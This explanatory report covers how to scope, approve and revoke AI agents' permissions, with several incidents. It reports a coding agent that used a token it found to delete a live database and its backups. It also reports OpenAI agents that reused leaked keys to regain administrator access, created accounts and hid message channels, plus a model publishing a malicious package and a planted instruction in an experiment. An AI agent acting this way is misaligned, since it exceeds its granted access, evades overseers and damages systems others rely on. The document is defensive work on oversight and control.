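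In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it administrator rights. If an action would always be refused, a fixed rule that blocks it is better than asking a person for approval, because nobody can then approve it by accident.

Sending an action to a person doesn't guarantee a good decision. Participants in Yan's study approved overreach in these kinds of categories. It helps to keep the list of actions that need approval short, make the requests informative, and send the most serious ones to someone who isn't waiting for the agent to finish.

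### No answer means no

If nobody answers a request, the harness should refuse it. Treating silence as approval would give an agent the most freedom when its approver is asleep or has too many requests to read. An attacker could also get actions approved by flooding the approver with requests. When Claude Code runs with no user to ask, it ends the process once the classifier has blocked too many actions.

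A reviewing model can also fail to answer, and Claude Code treats that as a block. When Yang and colleagues replaced its reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5, the model refused to give a verdict on any of the 197 requests that reached the second step. In one set of tests, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23. Users would notice that within an hour and complain, but they might not notice for months if the product approved unanswered requests instead.

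Refusing approval partway through a task can cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records, for example, may leave both the old and new databases unusable. The person approving the task should therefore decide before it starts, and the approval should cover every step needed to finish or reverse it.

### Who may grant access

In an organization, the person responsible for a system should decide who may use it, and the person who wants a job done often isn't responsible for every system involved. The engineer can let the payment agent run tests on the engineer's own project. The tracker's administrator should decide whether the agent can access tickets, because they contain customers' details. Whoever maintains the company's network rules should approve access to the package registry, and the owner of the live payment service should approve the release. An engineer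 who lends the agent a personal login bypasses all of these approvers.

Administrators can set limits and let users choose within them. In Claude Code, they can fix the permission mode for the whole organization or disable auto mode. Anthropic argues that when approving an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks, administrators should set a limit with no exceptions.

Files in a project should not be able to grant access, since anyone who contributes to the project, including an agent, can edit them. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that a project's settings can't switch on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks.

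### Human oversight in EU law

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Developers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organization that uses it.

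Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Being aware of fatigue doesn't prevent it, and a company whose reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would struggle to call its oversight effective. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one specialist complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

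These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, but one that repairs payment tests probably would not.

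## Limiting permissions in scope and time, and taking them back

The people who approve the payment agent's access also have to decide how narrow it should be and when it should end. PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026 because a token allowed far more than its purpose required. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a credential didn't work. The agent searched unrelated files and found a token meant for managing web domains. The token also gave full control of the company's cloud infrastructure, and the agent used it to delete the database and the backups stored with it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

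Nobody could have taken the token back in nine seconds. A token that covered only web domains would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to notice the agent's mistake. Revocation (taking back a permission) is more useful against slower harm and access people have forgotten about.

### Six ways to narrow a permission

People can narrow a permission along six dimensions:

- resource: which file, ticket, account or server the agent may use
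- action: whether it may read, change, delete or send
- amount: how many requests it may make, or how much money or data it may move
- duration: when the permission ends
- task: which job the permission is for
- right to pass it on: whether the agent may give some of its access to another agent

A permission can be narrow in some of these dimensions and still be dangerous. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares several kinds of token in a test of agents. Its broad token names one agent, one task and one service, and has an expiry time, but it doesn't restrict actions or resources. Until the token expires, the agent can do anything the service offers.

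Limits on amount matter most for payments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a bank server that checks payments against the user's task. If the task is to send 10.00 to one account, the server refuses any other amount or recipient, whatever caused the agent to request it. A sample authorization in *CONTINUITY* (2026) caps a transfer at 20,000 cents, and the permit used to execute it works only once.

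The right to pass access on needs a rule of its own, because agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. *AGENTCAP* (2026) lets an agent derive a new permission from its own only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of times agents may still pass the permission on. The marked letters refer to the new permission. Because d must fall each time the permission is passed on, a permission that starts with d = 2 can pass through at most two more agents.

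*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies a similar rule to purposes and destinations. In its example, an agent that summarizes confidential contracts may send text to the user and to internal systems. This first agent can create a formatting agent that may send text only to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address to the formatting agent's allowed destinations, the system refuses before the formatting agent receives anything.

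Comparing each new permission with its parent doesn't by itself limit the total. An agent with ten calls left could give ten calls to each of three helpers, for a total of 30. Preventing this requires a count across the whole task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets ceilings on irreversible effects and computing cost, and the software surrounding the agent tracks both for the session.

### The payment agent's complete permission

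The engineer can now combine the earlier policies for code, the tracker and the network into one record:

```
agent:       payment-repair agent, for the engineer
task:        make the failing payment test pass

resource:    one new microVM
  action:    run the package installer and the tests
  amount:    100 processes, 4 GB, 15 minutes per run
resource:    payment code, package list, packages, temporary files
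  action:    read and write
resource:    rest of the project, except password files
  action:    read
resource:    ticket 4127
  action:    read text and comments
  amount:    20 reads
resource:    one package registry
  action:    download the approved package and its requirements
  amount:    300 requests, 200 MB

duration:    two hours; registry access ends after installation
ends early:  when the tests pass or the engineer cancels
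pass on:     no
```

An engineer who lends the agent a personal access token for the company's code repositories might be granting something like this:

```
agent:       anyone who holds the token
task:        any
resource:    every repository the engineer can open
action:      read, write, delete
amount:      no limit
duration:    one year
pass on:     yes, by copying the token
```

The broad token takes a minute to create and works for the next job too. The narrow record takes longer, and no single system can enforce all of it. The microVM, the tracker connector and the registry proxy each enforce a part, so the harness has to signal all three when the task ends. If one of them doesn't receive the signal, the part it enforces stays in effect.

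### Why permissions outlast the need for them

Most credentials expire at a set time rather than when the task ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was right when someone granted it but has since become stale or excessive. A request that was reasonable at the start of a job may later be wrong because the task is complete, the user has changed the instructions, or a file has become more sensitive.

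*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out that a long task may outlast the agent's first token. The software then has to renew the token safely, which is harder than issuing one that lasts for months. Silverlock notes that copies of a long-lived credential can remain in logs, memory and settings files after the task ends.

People also get little reward for removing old permissions. An unused permission causes no trouble on most days, and removing it might break a recovery procedure that runs once a year. Constantly asking people to renew permissions doesn't solve the problem either. *Authorization Architectures* warns that this tires them and leads them to choose broad options that save their approval for future requests.

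### An experiment with permissions that close early

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied permissions within a single task. A coding agent may need a file for ten minutes of a two-hour job, but most systems leave the file available for the whole job. Santos-Grueiro calls a temporary permission "lingering authority" if the agent can still use it after the part of the task that justified it has ended.

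Santos-Grueiro built a monitor called PORTICO that closes such permissions. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a project's main interface file and carry the change into a second file that converts data for storage. The steps are:

1. Before the task, someone writes a contract. It gives the agent the main file and its tests, lists the second file as available on request, and forbids unrelated notes.
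2. The agent asks for the second file. PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, for stated actions and during that grant.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle. If the agent uses it again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

The agent can't extend a grant by writing that it still needs the file. PORTICO responds only to trusted events, such as a test that PORTICO itself started, a new stage in the workflow or a person's approval. Reopening a closed grant requires another such event.

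The central experiment compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never canceled its grants. Both systems completed all ten runs. When the agent tried to reread a file after the grant should have ended, PORTICO blocked it all ten times and the other system allowed it all ten times. In six further cases, a model received a planted instruction to reuse an old permission to change a file, alter version control data or contact an outside server. PORTICO blocked all six, and the other system carried out all six.

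These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they were nearly guaranteed, since one system canceled permissions and the other didn't. They don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work. On 14 tasks in real open-source projects, every system tested, including the one that gave the agent full access, finished every task without breaking the contract.

The cost in completed tasks is more informative:

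| Tasks | PORTICO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 37 small coding tasks, five runs each | 161 of 185 (87%) | 180 of 185 (97%) with a fixed list of permissions |
| Further tests on real projects | 31 of 42 (74%) | 42 of 42 (100%) with the same grants, never canceled |

The first comparison combines the effect of closing permissions with the effect of granting narrow ones. When PORTICO gave the agent only its initial permissions, with no way to request more, the agent completed 21% of these tasks. The second comparison better isolates the effect of closing them, and in it PORTICO lost about a quarter of the tasks. Santos-Grueiro attributes the losses to contracts that closed access too early, the lack of a trusted way to reopen it, and models that didn't ask for a new grant.

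Most of the tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model. In a trial of three tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three with or without closure. Stronger models may therefore lose less, but three tasks are too few to be sure. Santos-Grueiro also didn't measure how long people take to write the contracts.

Losing a quarter of tasks is too much for most companies, but they don't have to close every permission early. Closing early makes the most sense for access that is dangerous and rarely needed twice. The payment agent doesn't need the registry after installation, so ending that access barely affects its work. It may need to reread the ticket several times, and access to one ticket poses little risk, so that permission can last until the task ends.

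### Ways to revoke access

Revocation is harder if a service can check a token without contacting anyone. Many tokens carry a digital signature, and a service that checks only the signature can accept a token that the issuer has revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revoking a token checked offline as extremely hard or impossible. It considers two alternatives, checking a central service each time, which slows every request, and issuing tokens that last about five minutes, so that access ends soon after the issuer refuses to renew them.

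Another approach is to put a program between the agent and the resource. *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974) examined this approach for capabilities, the references that Hardy later favored. Programs could copy a capability and pass it on, so the owner had no practical way to recover every copy. A "caretaker" program solves this by holding the capability itself. Other programs receive only the right to call the caretaker. If the owner gives the caretaker a weaker capability, every copy of that right weakens at once.

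Redell objected that calling a caretaker for each access was inefficient and changed how programs used the resource, and then designed a system with revocation built in. The delay matters much less for an agent that spends a second or more waiting for the model. The payment agent's tracker connector and registry proxy are already caretakers, so the engineer can cut off either one without finding every copy of a credential. If each agent has a separate caretaker, an arrangement Redell also described, the engineer can stop one agent without stopping the others.

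Closing the network and stopping the process are blunter methods. The delays below assume that someone has already decided to act.

| Method | Delay | If the service behind it is down |
|---|---|---|
| Let a short-lived token expire | Up to the token's full lifetime | Tokens work until they expire; then every agent stops, including the well-behaved ones |
| Check a central list at each use | Until the next request, plus any delay in updating the list | All requests fail, or revoked tokens work again, depending on how someone configured it |
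| Switch off an intermediary | Until the next request | Nothing gets through, unless the agent has another route |
| Close the network | Usually seconds, but open connections may survive | The last rules stay in force, so an open route stays open |
| Stop the process | Usually seconds | No checking service is needed, but someone must still control the machine |

Refusing requests while the central list is down is safe but unpopular. If an administrator allows them until the list is fixed, revocation stops working for everyone.

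These methods may not stop work that the agent has already passed to another system. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent puts a job in another company's queue. The agent's owner then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its process has ended. The job can still run because the other company has already accepted it.

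Zhu and Wang propose that people first stop all new permissions from the canceled source, then have each outside service refuse anything that depends on it. In their tests, neither canceling the task alone nor stopping new permissions alone blocked a scheduled action, but adding the refusal at the service did. Their system reports that an agent has stopped, that it hasn't, or that its status is unknown, and it never treats an unknown status as success. The method depends on cooperation from every service involved, which a company can't always get.

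### How long an agent keeps access

With expiring tokens, the worst case occurs when the issuer renews a token just before it learns of the decision to stop the agent. *VERA* (2026) gives a formula for how much the agent can still do:

operations still possible = v × (L + δ)

Here v is the number of operations per second, L is the token's lifetime and δ is the time the decision takes to reach the systems that enforce it. Suppose the agent makes two requests a second and the decision takes ten seconds to arrive:

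| Token lifetime | Longest remaining access | Average remaining access | Most requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 min 10 s | 2 min 40 s | 620 |
| 1 hour | 1 h 10 s | 30 min 10 s | 7,220 |
| 1 day | 24 h 10 s | 12 h 10 s | 172,820 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 6 months | 63 million |

The average assumes that people are equally likely to make the decision at any point in a token's life. Shortening the lifetime from a year to an hour removes nearly all the exposure. But the agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds, so even a five-minute token would have given it time to do the same damage more than 30 times. Against an agent that fast, most of the protection comes from limiting which resources the token can reach and which actions it allows.

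Very short token lifetimes also make agents depend on the token issuer. A thousand agents with five-minute tokens need 200 renewals a minute, and if the issuer fails for more than five minutes, all of them stop. A one-hour lifetime may be better for a low-risk agent.

Renewal needs a limit too, or an agent can keep renewing a five-minute token forever. In Silverlock's model, each renewal rechecks the task's original permissions and can't extend the task's maximum lifetime. The payment agent would therefore lose access after two hours even if everyone had forgotten about it.

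### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking a permission changes what an agent can do next, but some of the earlier effects remain.

Revoking an agent's access doesn't retrieve data it has already sent to someone else. It also doesn't erase text the model has received, so data the agent has only read may remain in the conversation. If the payment agent loses access to ticket 4127, it can repeat the ticket's contents through any connection it still has.

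A copied credential keeps working until someone revokes it, whatever happens to the agent that made the copy. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it on July 19 to regain administrator access. A stolen signing key is worse because its holder can create new credentials. Replacing the key is the reliable fix, but it also invalidates the legitimate credentials that depend on the old key.

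Accounts that an agent created have their own passwords and permissions, so they keep working after people revoke the original credential. Some may be on outside services that the company doesn't control. OpenAI couldn't revoke the Hugging Face credentials that its agents had taken, so it had to contact Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.

Other people may also have started using what the agent made. Fifteen systems had installed Mythos 5's malicious package before PyPI removed it. Even a harmless change can be hard to reverse. If the payment agent's repair has been live for a week, removing it could break orders that customers have since placed.

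### OpenAI's emergency withdrawal of access

OpenAI withdrew its agents' access twice in July 2026. The first time, after its package service was compromised, it revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential.

The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. That day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again. On July 9, agents obtained one-year access tokens for the service.

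OpenAI had removed the credentials and repaired the faults it knew about, but agents could still contact the service, which had other flaws. The repair would have looked successful to anyone who saw the early attempts fail.

The second withdrawal went much further.

| Date in July (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 19, 17:37 | Responders began stopping the hacking tests |
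| 20, first hours | They removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 package repositories used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers |
| 20 | They blocked the test from starting again, denied outbound access to all workloads in the research sandboxes, and cut those workloads off from the package service |
| By 23 | OpenAI reported that it had stopped all workloads using the model's family, and locked down the weights |
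| 25 | It stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it |
| 29 | It found and shut down one more version from the same family |

This time OpenAI removed the accounts, the message channel, the network route and finally the model, so any one of them would have been much less useful to an agent that kept it. Denying all outbound access was very disruptive because it also interrupted research unrelated to the incident.

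The withdrawal also began late, with the first attempt to stop the tests coming five and a half hours after the alert. During that time an agent created another administrator account, which lasted about eight hours. The version found on July 29 had stayed available for six days after OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody answers, and on rules about who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return. The rule on pausing would probably have stopped the test after the June alert, because staff had linked the alert to real activity inside the network.

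### An order of steps

The incidents suggest roughly this order for withdrawing an agent's access:

1. Close its outbound connections, including those already open, and pause its machine without erasing it.
2. Stop issuing and renewing its credentials.
3. Revoke every credential it held or could have copied, all at once, and replace any keys that can create new ones.
4. Find and remove the accounts, scheduled jobs, queued requests and helper agents it created.
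5. Tell the owners of outside systems which credentials and data may be affected.
6. Rebuild the affected systems from clean copies, test the limits, and have a named person approve each permission that returns.

Closing connections comes first because it is quick and stops more data from leaving while people work out what happened. Pausing the machine stops damage inside it and preserves the evidence the later steps depend on. The fifth step should start as soon as responders know whom to tell, because outsiders may be losing data in the meantime.

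An attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner, shows why a company should revoke credentials all at once. The attackers were people, but the same lesson applies to AI agents. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, began replacing its credentials after an earlier breach, which it disclosed on March 1, 2026, but it missed some that still worked. On March 19 the attackers returned and published a malicious version of Trivy. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, the replacement took a few days, and the attackers could have used an old token during that time to read the new secrets. A company that issues new credentials before revoking the old ones may therefore expose the new ones to the intruder.

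### Rehearsing the withdrawal

A company can rehearse these steps on a harmless agent. For example, the payment company could have an agent read a dummy ticket once a second, withdraw its access, and note the time of the last successful read. The time from the withdrawal to that read is the real delay, which may be much longer than the designed delay if some service stores old decisions. The company can then repeat the test with the checking service switched off, with a second copy of the credential, and with a job already waiting in a queue.

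Rehearsals also test whether staff know who may stop valuable work at three in the morning, and whether that person is willing to do it.

The exercise interrupts work, so a small company might rehearse the full sequence once or twice a year and check individual credentials more often. In the rehearsal, the company should try more than one way to regain access, which would be a better check than the three failed requests after OpenAI's first rebuild.
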